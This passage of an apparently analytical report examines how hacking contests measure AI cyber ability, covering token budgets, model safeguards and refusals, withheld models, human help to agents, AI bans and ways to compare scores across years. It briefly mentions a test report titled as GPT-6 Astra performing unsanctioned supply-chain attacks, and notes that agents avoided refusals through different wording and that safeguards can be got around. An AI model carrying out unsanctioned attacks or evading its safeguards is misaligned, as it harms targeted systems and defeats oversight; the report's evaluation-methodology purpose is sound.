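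Contest scoreboards list ranks and scores but rarely show how many tokens or how much money each entrant used. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticize AI companies for the same omission. They object that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave contest-style results without the scaffold, token use or cost, and that some problems took up to 30 attempts. Their own company advertises its agent as cheap to run, so it would gain from comparisons that include cost. A reader who knows the budget can at least guess whether a low score reflects the model's ability or limited spending.

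### Safeguards and unreleased models

A score also depends on which version of a model the tester can use. A released model can perform quite differently with its safeguards on than with them off, and unreleased models may be able to do more than either version. Contests mostly measure released models with safeguards on, since those are what an ordinary team can buy. The main exceptions are open models, which a team can run on its own computers without the developer's filters, and occasional entries by AI companies.

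Safeguards include training a model to refuse, separate programs that block suspicious requests, and closer monitoring of risky accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a contest entrant's requests set off such a safeguard, the newer model could score lower than the older one even if it were much better at hacking.

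It is hard to say how often refusals lower scores in contests. In the William & Mary contest, several human players named refusals as the most frustrating part of using AI. The autonomous agents didn't have the same trouble, though they used the same models on the same problems, probably because their requests were worded differently. Organisers can't correct for safeguards with a fixed adjustment, because safeguards may lower the scores of two entrants using the same model by quite different amounts.

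Government testers can avoid the problem by getting the safeguards removed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its Zero Energy results do not reflect what the models do in public use. Those results are the right ones for judging what could happen if someone stole a model or found a reliable way around its safeguards. A contest may more accurately show what an ordinary criminal can do with a subscription.

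A public contest can miss what the most capable models can do if entrants don't have access to them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. AISI also had access, and according to The Decoder, no model had completed the Cooling Tower range before the newer version of Mythos Preview did. An open contest that spring might have given no sign that a model could complete the range, even if thousands of teams had entered and used every publicly available model.

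In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. In a contest, an agent listed as running on Fable 5 may therefore have used the weaker model for just the steps that looked most like hacking. The score would then reflect both models, and neither the organiser nor the reader could easily tell how much each contributed.

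### Testing inside the company

AI companies and the institutes they work with have better access than any contest entrant. They can test a model months before release, switch off its safeguards, run it hundreds of times, and read every log. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that its early tests couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes another pre-release test, with the programs that block hacking requests turned off. No contest could have provided either warning in time for the release decision.

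However, evaluators such as AISI have fewer people looking for ways to draw out a model's abilities than a public competition does. AISI says that in its study of token budgets it chose simple techniques, and didn't tune a scaffold to each test, to find what anyone could get out of a model. That makes the results easy to reproduce, but someone with a better technique could get a higher score.

Different testers can also reach quite different results with the same model. In September 2026, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, the same model beat AISI's hardened Zero Energy range. The targets and conditions differed, so the findings don't strictly conflict. But anyone who had read the September result as a limit on the model, rather than on what one set of tests had brought out, would have been surprised by the December result.

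Whether crowds would close the gap depends on what is missing. In 2024 it was often an idea, such as giving the model a debugger. By 2026 it was in large part money to spend on tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no particular skill from the operator. Standard tools have also improved. At William & Mary, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 came within one problem of the best specialised agent, so a crowd of clever developers would have added little to a tool anyone could download. Scaffolds seem to matter more on long tasks, as the ARTEMIS results on a live network suggested, so crowdsourcing is likely to be most useful for tasks much longer than the typical contest problem.

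A company could get some of the crowd's ideas without sharing an unreleased model by running the best published contest agents, such as the one from Veria Labs, on that model with the safeguards off. But agents tuned to last year's models may work poorly with new ones, and the developers who could adapt them wouldn't have access to the new model.

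## Separating the AI's work from the human's

A person who watches an agent and steps in when it gets stuck can raise its score, just as a better scaffold or a larger budget can. Many contest entries that count as AI have someone doing this. A flag looks the same whoever found it, so the score doesn't show how much of the work the person did.

### From human alone to agent alone

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines. Four levels are enough to grade automation in hacking contests.

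| Level | Who chooses the next step | What the person does during the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The person | Everything, with ordinary software |
| Human with assistant | Mostly the person | Asks a model for help, runs what it suggests, submits the flag |
| Agent with supervisor | Mostly the agent | Watches, restarts it, gives hints or briefly takes over |
| Agent alone | The agent | Nothing between the start and the last flag |

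*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run unattended. An agent's autonomy therefore doesn't show how capable it is, and when a person competes with an AI assistant, a high score may be due to the model's skill or the person's.

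The level of human involvement can also change within a single entry. At picoCTF in 2025, an Anthropic researcher spent part of the contest typing problems into Claude's ordinary chat website and discussing them with it. At other times Claude had access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and made much faster progress. The final score of 32 problems combines both, according to Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). Claude's entry in AI vs. Humans the same month was much closer to an agent working alone, since it ran unattended after its late start.

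A typical scoreboard gives a team's name, its points and the times of its solves. At a Florida State University contest in November 2025, "Team 186" won with 215 points, ahead of human teams with 205 and 200. The team was running the AI agent described in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), but its name didn't show that. Teams with a long record of human play also sometimes let an agent do most of their solving. The scoreboard therefore doesn't measure AI skill cleanly, and a player who has repeatedly won Australia's largest contest complained in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that it no longer measures human skill cleanly either.

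### Neurogrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box tried to separate the AI's work from the human's at its Neurogrid competition. AI-agent teams and human-only teams competed in separate fields, with 72 hours to work on the same 36 problems. The company published the results in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report for heads of corporate security. The report recommends training in AI-assisted security work, which Hack The Box sells.

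| | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Tried at least one problem | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one problem | 87 | 441 |
| Most problems solved by one team | 32 | 36 |

AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams, counting every team that tried a problem. The advantage shrank towards the top of the field, to 2.84 times in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. The best human team solved three problems that no AI team solved.

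Hack The Box calculated these figures by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each problem, then averaging the ratios.

| Problem | AI solve rate | Human solve rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |

The mean of the three ratios is 4.2, but on average the AI teams solved only 1.9 times as many problems as the human teams (31.3% versus 16.8%). Most of the difference between 4.2 and 1.9 comes from the hard problem, which almost nobody solved.

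Hack The Box explains that its method stops the problems with the most participation from dominating the result. This aim is reasonable, but the method gives a lot of weight to rare events. Suppose four of the 120 AI teams and one of the 958 human teams solve a problem. The ratio of the AI solve rate to the human solve rate is then about 32. If a second human team solves the problem, the ratio drops to about 16, and the mean over all 36 problems falls by more than 0.4.

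Other figures in the report allow a rough estimate of the simpler ratio. Among teams that solved at least one problem, AI teams solved 27% of the problems and human teams 16%. Spread over all the teams that tried one, this comes to about 19.6% and 7.4%, a ratio of 2.7. The averaging method therefore seems to account for the rise from 2.7 to 3.2. Leaving out the teams that solved nothing brings the ratio down to 1.7. (This is almost the same as the figure for the top 5%, apparently by coincidence.)

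None of these ratios measures how much AI improves a team, because the teams chose their own track. Connecting an agent to the contest took some technical skill and preparation, which probably kept out many casual players. A better test would assign similar teams to the two tracks at random.

The comparison of the best teams has a different weakness. There were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, so even if the two groups had been equally able, the best team overall would have been human about 89% of the time. The top 5% of the active AI teams also contained only six teams.

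Hack The Box says the AI teams had humans in the loop, so the contest compared supervised agents with people who were supposed to be working without AI. The report doesn't mention any check that those people weren't using it.

### Whether BoxPwnr was autonomous

*Neurogrid CTF*, an unusually detailed account by the fifth-place entrant, 0ca, reports that an agent called BoxPwnr captured 38 of the 45 flags (some problems had more than one) "without any manual intervention". 0ca solved nothing by hand, but started the agents, watched for Claude Code or Codex to stop, and encouraged them to try new approaches when they gave up.

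The account lists 30 problems on which the agents captured at least one flag:

- BoxPwnr solved 18 with its own automated loop, first with a free model and then with stronger ones.
- Claude Code and Codex, the agents that sometimes needed encouragement, produced seven more.
- The other five appear under the heading "Human-in-the-Loop". For these 0ca worked interactively with Claude in the programming tool Cursor.

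Most of BoxPwnr's own solves were probably close to "agent alone." The seven from Claude Code and Codex fit "agent with supervisor," and the five from Cursor could fit either that category or "human with assistant." The scoreboard showed only the combined result, which was fifth place.

Urging a stalled agent to continue may or may not count as human help. "Try another approach" contains no security knowledge, and if a short program sent it every time the agent stopped, it would be part of the scaffold. But a person who has read the agent's work may encourage it only when it seems close to an answer. A practical test is whether a timer could have sent the same message. A timer could send "keep going" but not "look at the login page again". 0ca published records of most of the sessions, so others can apply this test to many of the solves, although at least two records are missing.

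The winning agent's autonomy was also unclear. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call their agent, CAI, autonomous, but they also write that it gets through contests "with humans teleoperating". In a solo paper six months earlier, Mayoral-Vilches had criticised the security industry for using the word too freely, and had rated existing "autonomous" hacking tools 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 because people still had to review unusual cases and strategic decisions.

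### People with an assistant

At the William & Mary contest, Tang and colleagues observed what players did with an AI assistant. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and received CTFriend, a chat assistant that ran the same Claude models as the autonomous agents. These players submitted the flags themselves. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 participants.

The players mostly delegated to the assistant, although they had expected to work differently. Before the contest, 80% said they would use trial and error, and many planned to refine answers with the assistant or check its suggestions. In the contest itself, the most common approach was to paste in the whole problem with an instruction such as "solve this". Most players had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the player sending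 back the output was 23 seconds, and players rejected fewer than 1% of the commands.

The person who wrote the contest's problems read some of the logs and thought that players were often just acting as an interface between the model and the computer. In those cases the model was choosing most of the steps, although the team was nominally a human with an assistant.

Results depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Players who reported a lot of experience with AI succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little experience. Strong players told it what they had already noticed, for example that a server seemed to delay its replies on purpose. Some of the weakest teams kept resubmitting the whole problem, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time.

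Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Their best evidence is that the strongest agents beat most of the human teams with the same models. Part of that gap may come from the chat format, though, since the agents could run commands and install tools themselves, while the players had to copy output back and forth. Players with AI experience may also have been more able in general. But it did seem to help people who knew little about security: 64% of those with AI experience reached a middling or high score. (The percentages fit a group of 11 people, so this is weak evidence.)

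A small amount of human help can change an agent's rank. With hints, the best agent at William & Mary solved two more problems, which raised its score to 5,700 points and would have moved it from second place to first.

Xi and colleagues compared levels of autonomy at the 2025 CSAW contest, where teams had 16 problems to solve. The 17 teams that worked by talking to a model solved 2.7 problems on average. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined the two methods averaged 7.7. The order fits the William & Mary results, but it is weak evidence because only five teams used autonomous agents, and they chose their own methods.

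The labels were also imprecise. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify 48 conversations from the teams that worked by talking to a model. By its classifications, the model had led the problem-solving in 29 of them, usually after about two rounds of messages. Two people checked 15 of the classifications and agreed with 12.

### Bans and how organisers enforce them

Some organisers have tried to restore the distinction by banning AI. RITSEC CTF, run by students at the Rochester Institute of Technology, took place on CTFtime's listing from 3 to 5 April 2026. Its rules let players ask a chatbot what a type of attack is, but they couldn't give it any of the contest's files. The organisers looked for four signs of cheating:

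- Some problems would take a good player 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time, so a very fast solve looked suspicious. Teams had to submit flags as soon as they found them, which ruled out the excuse that they had been saving them up.
- Suspected teams had to explain their solutions. Honest players tended to do so with enthusiasm, while others sent polished text that they couldn't discuss.
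- Some teams sent in solution scripts with the typical formatting of a model's code.
- A model that can't solve a problem often invents a plausible flag, and a careless team submits it. This accounted for most of the disqualifications.

The organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams. Of CTFtime's 50 highest-ranked teams, 36 entered, and 28 of those lost their places. About 20 teams appealed, and one succeeded.

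These checks mainly caught careless teams. A team could have passed if it tested its flags, waited a plausible time and learned the solution well enough to explain it. The organisers also concentrated on roughly the top 50 teams, and they expected that a wider search would have found many more. Some bans may also have been unfair. One entrant complained in the CTFtime comments of "vague rules leading to half of the scoreboard banned".

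One of the organisers believed that staff of two AI companies, Anthropic and Z.ai, were behind two of the banned teams. The Z.ai team identified itself when it asked to return. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards against a repeat.

At BYUCTF 2026, which also banned AI, the organisers disqualified 65 teams before they had ten clean ones for the final leaderboard. That figure is not a count of teams that used AI. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026) explains that AI use was often hard to prove, and that the most common other offence the organisers detected was using a second account to get around limits on guesses. Most of the banned teams were disqualified because of one member.

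LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, has the simplest rule, a complete ban on generative AI, including autocomplete. *The no-LLM policy* says that the organisers won't enforce the ban. They point out that contests have always relied on trust to stop teams from sharing flags, and that a determined player could run a model on a laptop. Even without enforcement, the ban may change how honest teams play.

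The on-site final made cheating riskier because the players were all in one place. EPFL (2026) reports that ten teams, totalling 80 players, had eight hours for about 20 problems, one of which involved fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string. Several players praised the ban. Their view may not be typical, because 80% of those who filled in a feedback form at Ph0wn, another 2026 contest, had no grudge against AI, according to *CTFs and AI*.

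### Brackets without prizes

In March 2026, KalmarCTF let teams declare that they made little use of AI and ranked them on a separate scoreboard. That scoreboard had no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. Several players praised the idea on CTFtime.

The University of Massachusetts's capture-the-flag competition had an "Old Fashioned" division that allowed chatbots for questions, scripts and debugging, but not agents that take a problem and return the flag (UMassCTF, 2026). The division offered no prizes and relied on an honour system. It therefore combined people working alone with people using an AI assistant.

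Its regular division was even more mixed, because teams could choose whether to use agents. Teams in the Old Fashioned division could also submit the same flags in the regular one to earn points towards their CTFtime ranking. The regular scoreboard was therefore not a reliable record of AI performance, since it included some teams that had deliberately avoided AI.

### Agent accounts and logs

Organisers can also identify the agents instead of the people. *Integrating AI tools into cyber team assessments* (b3rt0ll0, 2025) explains that since July 2025 players have been able to connect AI tools to Hack The Box contests with a personal token, which organisers can allow or disable. A token shows that an agent submitted a flag, but a person may have told the agent how to find it. A person can also paste in a flag that an agent found.

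A full log gives more evidence of who did the work. Xi and colleagues required conversation logs from people and complete records of actions from agents, and they gave no points for a correct flag with no apparent source. Over two years they rejected eight submissions, including two that the scoreboard would have counted as ordinary solves. In one, a script worked through several sensible steps of code-breaking and then printed a flag that someone had written into it. In the other, a supposedly autonomous agent had been sent a message identifying the weakness, with instructions for exploiting it.

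The remaining weakness is that the teams supplied the logs and could have edited them, or solved a problem elsewhere and disguised the answer as general advice in the agent's instructions. Supervising the contest in person reduces this risk. Imperial College London's *IN-CYPHER Hackathon* brought teams to one site, banned human intervention and ranked them by how much their agents solved without help.

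### What would measure the AI

Bans and low-AI brackets can make a contest fairer for people, but they are poor ways to measure AI. A ban removes AI results from the scoreboard, or leaves them there under human names if it fails. But a well-policed human field does provide a human baseline for agents, which an open contest no longer does.

Organisers could best measure an agent alone by running a separate agent track, in which teams hand over their software before the organisers release the problems. The organisers would run the software and keep the logs. DARPA's 2016 contest, in which machines played on a sealed network, was stricter. Today's agents usually need a connection to the company that runs the model, but the organisers could record everything that passes through it, so nobody could secretly give the agent the answer to a new problem. One broken tool might ruin an agent's score,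 however, because its developers couldn't repair it during the contest, so the result would be a lower bound on what the agent can do.

After a round in which agents work alone, organisers could hold a second round in which developers may help with the problems their agents failed, with every message recorded. Publishing both scores would show how much difference the help made. The second score probably matters more for judging danger, since a criminal has no reason to withhold help from a stuck agent.

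But the second score also depends on how much the helper knows. At William & Mary, a hint to stop trying to run a program and study its code instead took some knowledge of reverse engineering, while supplying the file that the firewall had blocked took none. If an agent needs only a missing file or a message to keep going, a novice could probably get the same result. If it needs an expert to point out the weakness, the score overstates how much the agent would help someone without that expertise. The organisers should therefore publish the type of help behind each flag as well as the totals.

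## Comparing results from one year to the next

Suppose organisers ran agents on sealed machines, logged every message and repeated the contest each year. If the best agent solved 50% of the problems one year and 60% the next, organisers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether agents had improved or the second set of problems was easier.

The problems, entrants, rules, duration and available tools commonly change between editions. At DEF CON, the organisers changed too. The Nautilus Institute stepped down after running four editions, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), and DEF CON chose a group called the Benevolent Bureau of Birds to run the 2026 contest. The new organisers set the problems and introduced new rules on AI.

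The number of teams also seems to have changed. UBC Computer Science's *UBC wins fourth consecutive time at world-renowned "Capture the Flag" hacking competition* (2025) reports over 2,000 teams for 2025, and An's *RaonSecure Co., Ltd.'s White Hat Hacker Advances to the Finals* (2026) reports 686 for 2026. Twelve teams reached the finals each year, so a finalist was in the top 0.6% in 2025 and the top 1.7% in 2026. The 2025 count may include teams that registered but never played. If so, the field may hardly have changed, but the percentiles still can't be compared.

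Some organisers now deliberately design problems that are hard for AI to solve. TISC, a contest in Singapore, held its 2026 final in April with 50 players and five problems. In *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*, uzyn (2026) reports that the organisers worked hard to stop language models, especially Claude Opus and Mythos, from solving the problems easily. If organisers succeeded at this every year, the best agent's score would stay flat even as agents improved.

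### picoCTF from 2021 to 2026

The longest record comes from picoCTF, whose organisers published six years of results. Kearns and colleagues looked mainly at problems rated hard and teams near the top.

| Year | Hard problems solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
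| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The contest ran for 14 days until 2024 and for 10 days after that. The 2022 edition had more problems than usual, so its points gap isn't comparable with the others.

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every problem, and only speed separated them. One team finished in under eight hours. The median time before anyone solved a hard problem fell to five minutes, from a range of 40 to 340 minutes over the previous five years. The mean was 29 minutes, so a few hard problems must have taken much longer. Across the whole field, the average solve rate for hard problems rose from 5–7% to above 18%. Nearly half of the active first-time participants solved at least one hard problem, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years.

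Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause. They also consider whether the problems got easier, flags leaked or entrants got stronger. The timing of the solves is good evidence against leaks, but their arguments against the other two explanations are weaker.

The organisers say that the 2026 problems were as complex as before and used kinds of flaw that had once taken days to solve, but they are judging their own problems. The many measures that changed in 2026 don't add much support for that judgement, because easier problems would change all of them too. More teams would solve everything, they would do it sooner, and the gaps would close.

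Results also varied a good deal between earlier editions. The solve rate of teams ranked 6 to 50 rose by 21 percentage points from 2021 to 2022, slightly more than its 19-point rise in 2026. The median first-solve time had already varied more than eightfold, about as much as it fell in 2026. Ordinary variation explains less well why the 2026 results were outside the earlier range on all these measures, including the field-wide solve rate, which had barely changed in five years.

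On stronger entrants, Kearns and colleagues argue that a more talented field would have improved uniformly. Instead, newcomers did much better while returning players improved less often. Among players who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% raised their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. But percentiles are relative. If a crowd of strong newcomers arrives, returning players will slip down the ranking even if they have improved, so this pattern is just what an influx of talent would produce. The earlier group also consists only of 800 people who played in both 2021 and 2022. (The researchers themselves point to the rising standard of the field as part of the explanation, and add that the later group of 3,824 probably included more casual players.)

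The number of teams may also have changed a lot. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams for 2026 but give no counts for the other five years. Anthropic ranked Claude's 2025 entry among 10,460 teams. If both counts were made the same way, the number of teams fell by more than two thirds in a year.

The fall in the number of teams, from 10,460 to 2,978, could by itself account for the rise in the field-wide solve rate. Six per cent of 10,460 is about 630, which is 21% of 2,978. So if thousands of casual teams stayed away and the rest did as well as before, the rate would more than triple. The two counts may not be comparable, and the researchers may have calculated the rate over some other group, so this is only a reason to treat the figure with caution.

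A smaller field can't explain the results at the top. If having fewer teams had any effect, it should have made 50th place easier to reach and first solves slower, yet the top 50 teams solved more problems and solved them faster. AI remains the best explanation, partly because models could solve around 90% of a benchmark of old picoCTF problems by late 2025.

The results can't show how much AI improved between 2025 and 2026, because they also depend on how many players used it. If a model could already solve most hard problems in 2025 but few teams had connected it to the contest, results would jump in 2026 as more teams started using it, even if the model hadn't changed. The best score in 2027 also can't be higher than the best score in 2026, which was already the maximum.

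### BSidesSF and Hack The Box

A player who wrote about the BSidesSF competition for Include Security took part in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open, which could handle the easy problems, and only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams did so, and every problem had at least 25 solves. The player came fifth in 2025, competing alone, and estimates that the same unaided effort would have placed about 75th in 2026.

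Someone who competes in both years can roughly judge whether the problems changed in difficulty. The writer didn't think they had become much easier, and thought that almost certainly no one could have solved some of the problems in 2025 that agents solved in 2026. But 75th place is a guess at how the writer would have done unaided in 2026, because the writer used Claude Code that year. Competing unaided again would have tested that guess.

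Hack The Box has three years of results from its contest for companies' security teams, which was called Business CTF in 2024 and the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark after that. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* gives the median time from the start of the event to a correct flag submission, and the number of teams that solved every challenge.

| Year | Median solve | Teams that solved everything |
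|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours | 15 |

The two measures improved at different times. About 80% of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025, when the number of full completions hardly changed. Most of the rise in completions came a year later, when the median fell by only two and a half hours. If better AI caused both improvements, it must have affected the two measures in different ways.

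The median could also fall for reasons unrelated to skill. It covers all the solves that teams recorded, so adding easy problems would lower it. It would also fall if teams gave up sooner, because a team that solves ten problems on the first day and then stops contributes ten early solves and no late ones.

Hack The Box acknowledges that the problems, the competitors, their preparation and their tools all changed over the period, and that its data cannot isolate a cause. One caption nevertheless describes the mix of difficulty as "comparable". Pogorelec is similarly cautious and reads the figures as evidence of when useful work happened. Hack The Box sells security training to the kind of team that enters, and in the report it encourages customers to combine AI with trained staff.

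In 2026 teams had 93 accounts designated for AI agents, of which 46 were active. Agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams, but in only 16 of the next 75. Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags. Either people still did most of the work, or they were using their own accounts to submit flags that AI had found. Strong teams may be quicker to adopt agents, so the concentration at the top doesn't show that agents improved those teams' rankings.

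Autonomous systems did the work in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, so the question of human help does not arise. DARPA reports that teams found 86% of the flaws planted for the August 2025 final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The share they patched rose from 25% to 68%. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but Shapira gives counts of 43 patches and 63 planted flaws, which make it a share of all planted flaws.

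The scores probably rose because the systems had improved, although larger budgets or easier planted flaws could also have contributed. Eliminating the weaker teams before the final can't have raised the scores, because they are combined totals of what all the teams found.

### Harder contests and the DEF CON finals

In contests for experts, teams did not solve every problem. Claude solved nothing in the DEF CON qualifying round of April 2025. Include Security reported that players at the finals that August solved two problems with major help from language models, but that the models weren't much use on the rest.

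The 2026 qualifying round doesn't provide a comparable figure for AI, because teams still had to be led by people. A joint Brazilian team of about 73 people solved 20 problems and finished 28th of 686. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes two problems on which the team used agents.

The first problem was a radio recording from an imaginary classroom answering system. One agent fitted the tones to a tidy pattern that did not lead to a solution. Other agents tried many ways of decoding the recording, but the team did not solve the problem during the contest.

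For the second problem, the team received photographs of paper strips showing the contents of network packets, supposedly carried by pigeons. People copied out the strips by hand. The strip with the administrator's eight-character login cookie was missing, but a team member saw that the packet's checksum, a number calculated from its whole contents, limited what those characters could be. The calculation also needed the exact time, which was in another missing line, and two people worked it out incorrectly. Another player had an agent infer the time from other packets, which left 34,800 possible cookies, few enough to try.

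The team's 28th-place finish reflects all this work combined. If the same team came 20th in 2027, the rank wouldn't show whether its agents, its people or its rivals had changed.

The finals in August 2026 are even less informative about AI, because there seems to be no public account of how much it helped. Georgia Tech (2026) announced that its students and their collaborators had won, and credited the students and their courses. The Korean company RaonSecure, which claimed 23 of the finalists, said before the event that they combined AI with specialist skill.

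A smaller contest at the same conference had a clearer result. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a car-security company, announced that its AI-assisted team had beaten 83 others in the Car Hacking Village contest and solved every challenge in 25 of the contest's 50 hours. It had come third the year before. The company credits both AI and its experts, so the improvement has at least two possible causes. A press release about a side event is also poor evidence about the main finals.

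Codegate may be more useful in future. 유 reported that 2026 was the first year an AI system played in the Codegate final, so there is no earlier result to compare with the system's 18th place. If the organisers invited the same system back unchanged, its next score would help show whether the problems had become harder or easier.

### Time horizons when people use AI

A time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, seems to avoid some of these difficulties, because it measures problems in minutes of human work instead of points. The evaluation group METR developed the method for software tasks, and Petrov and Volkov applied it to Cyber Apocalypse. The usual model is

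$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of solving a problem that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as problems get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half.

Petrov and Volkov took human times from Hack The Box's records. The clock starts when a participant downloads a problem's files or starts its server, and stops when the participant submits the flag. They estimated a horizon of about one hour from the median human time for each problem and whether the AI had solved it.

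The estimates depend on who counts as an expert, so Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with different percentages of the top teams. The results stayed within the same order of magnitude, which is reassuring, but they could still differ severalfold. Finishing times also include time spent sleeping or working on other problems, and people who never find the flag have no finishing time.

The larger problem in comparing years is that the human contestants can start using AI. Suppose an agent solves half of the problems that take people 60 minutes. The next year's problems are equally hard, but people now use AI assistants and solve each one in ten minutes. The same agent still solves half of them, so its time horizon appears to have fallen from 60 minutes to ten.

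The same effect can hide real progress. Even if the agent had become good enough to solve half of the problems that used to take people six hours, its measured horizon would still be 60 minutes, because people using AI would now solve those problems in an hour.

A sixfold change in human times is plausible, since first solves of hard problems at picoCTF became eight times faster in a single year. Organisers could avoid the effect by using times only from people working without AI, for example at a well-supervised contest like the on-site final of LakeCTF. Otherwise they would need to know how much human times had changed.

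### A reference agent

Organisers could measure how a contest changes between years by entering the same reference agent, with the same model, scaffold and budget, each time. Any large change in its results should come from the contest. If its time horizon fell from 60 minutes to ten, each minute of human time in the second year would correspond to six in the first. A new agent with a 30-minute horizon in the second year would then have a horizon of about 180 minutes on the first year's scale.

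The same idea works for the share of problems solved. In a simple logistic model, an agent's chance $p$ of solving a problem depends only on its ability $a$ and the problem's difficulty $d$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-d$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success. If every problem in a contest becomes harder by the same amount, every agent's odds fall by the same factor.

Suppose the reference agent solves 50% of the problems in year one and 30% in year two. Its odds fall from $0.5/0.5=1$ to $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$. A new agent solves 60% in year two, so its odds are $0.6/0.4=1.5$, which is 3.5 times the reference agent's. On year one's problems, its odds should also be 3.5 times the reference agent's, and there the reference agent's odds were 1. The new agent's expected score is therefore

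$$\frac{3.5}{1+3.5}\approx 78\%$$

If the best agent in year one had also scored 50%, the raw results would show an improvement of 10 percentage points, and the adjusted results would show 28.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The reference agent really is unchanged. A company may alter or withdraw a commercial model, so an open model that the organisers store themselves would be safer. The agent also shouldn't search the web, where new write-ups appear every week.
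- The change in difficulty affects both agents equally. If organisers write problems specifically to defeat the reference agent's model, its score will fall too far and the new agent will look better than it is.
- The problems within each year are about equally hard, or at least vary in a similar way in both years.

The last assumption can matter a lot. Suppose that in year two, a fifth of the problems are so easy that both agents solve them all, and another fifth are so hard that neither solves any. The reference agent must then solve one in six of the remaining problems to score 30% overall, and the new agent must solve two in three to score 60%. This makes the new agent's odds on those problems ten times the reference agent's, instead of 3.5 times. If all of year one's problems were equally hard, the new agent's expected score on them would be 91%. If year one had the same mixture as year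 two, its expected score would be 75%, close to the original 78%. Organisers can reduce this error by estimating each problem's difficulty separately, which requires results from many agents or repeated attempts.

Chance also makes the new agent's adjusted score uncertain. Its rough 95% range is 56% to 90% with 50 problems each year, and 42% to 94% with only 20, as in AI vs. Humans. A single reference agent in a small contest therefore can't reveal much beyond a large change.

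The two Hack The Box contests of March 2025 allow a crude test of the method, because three agents entered both, a week apart. The table uses Petrov and Volkov's counts, on the assumption that nobody changed the agents between contests.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 | 40 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 | 70 |
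| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 | 217 |

If the model were exactly right, the three factors would differ only by chance. They differ more than fivefold, but chance could explain this, because when an agent solves 19 of 20 problems, the estimate of its odds depends on a single failure. Palisade's trouble with external machines and CAI's early switch-off also lowered their results in the second contest.

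Even with this poor data, using a reference agent predicts CAI's score in the second contest better than assuming that it would match its score in the first. CAI scored 95% in the first contest and 32% in the second. Using React&Plan as the reference agent would have predicted 21% for the second contest, and using Palisade's Claude Code would have predicted 8%. Both predictions are too low, as expected when the reference agent has a handicap that CAI lacks.

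React&Plan's two solves also show why a reference agent can't be used indefinitely. If it solves none of the problems, or all of them, organisers can't tell how hard the problems are for it, and the formula stops working. They could enter several reference agents of different ability and introduce a new one before the old ones become useless. The old and new agents would both have to enter at least one contest so that organisers could link their results. Each link adds error, so a comparison over ten years is less certain than one between neighbouring years.

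### Relative scoring

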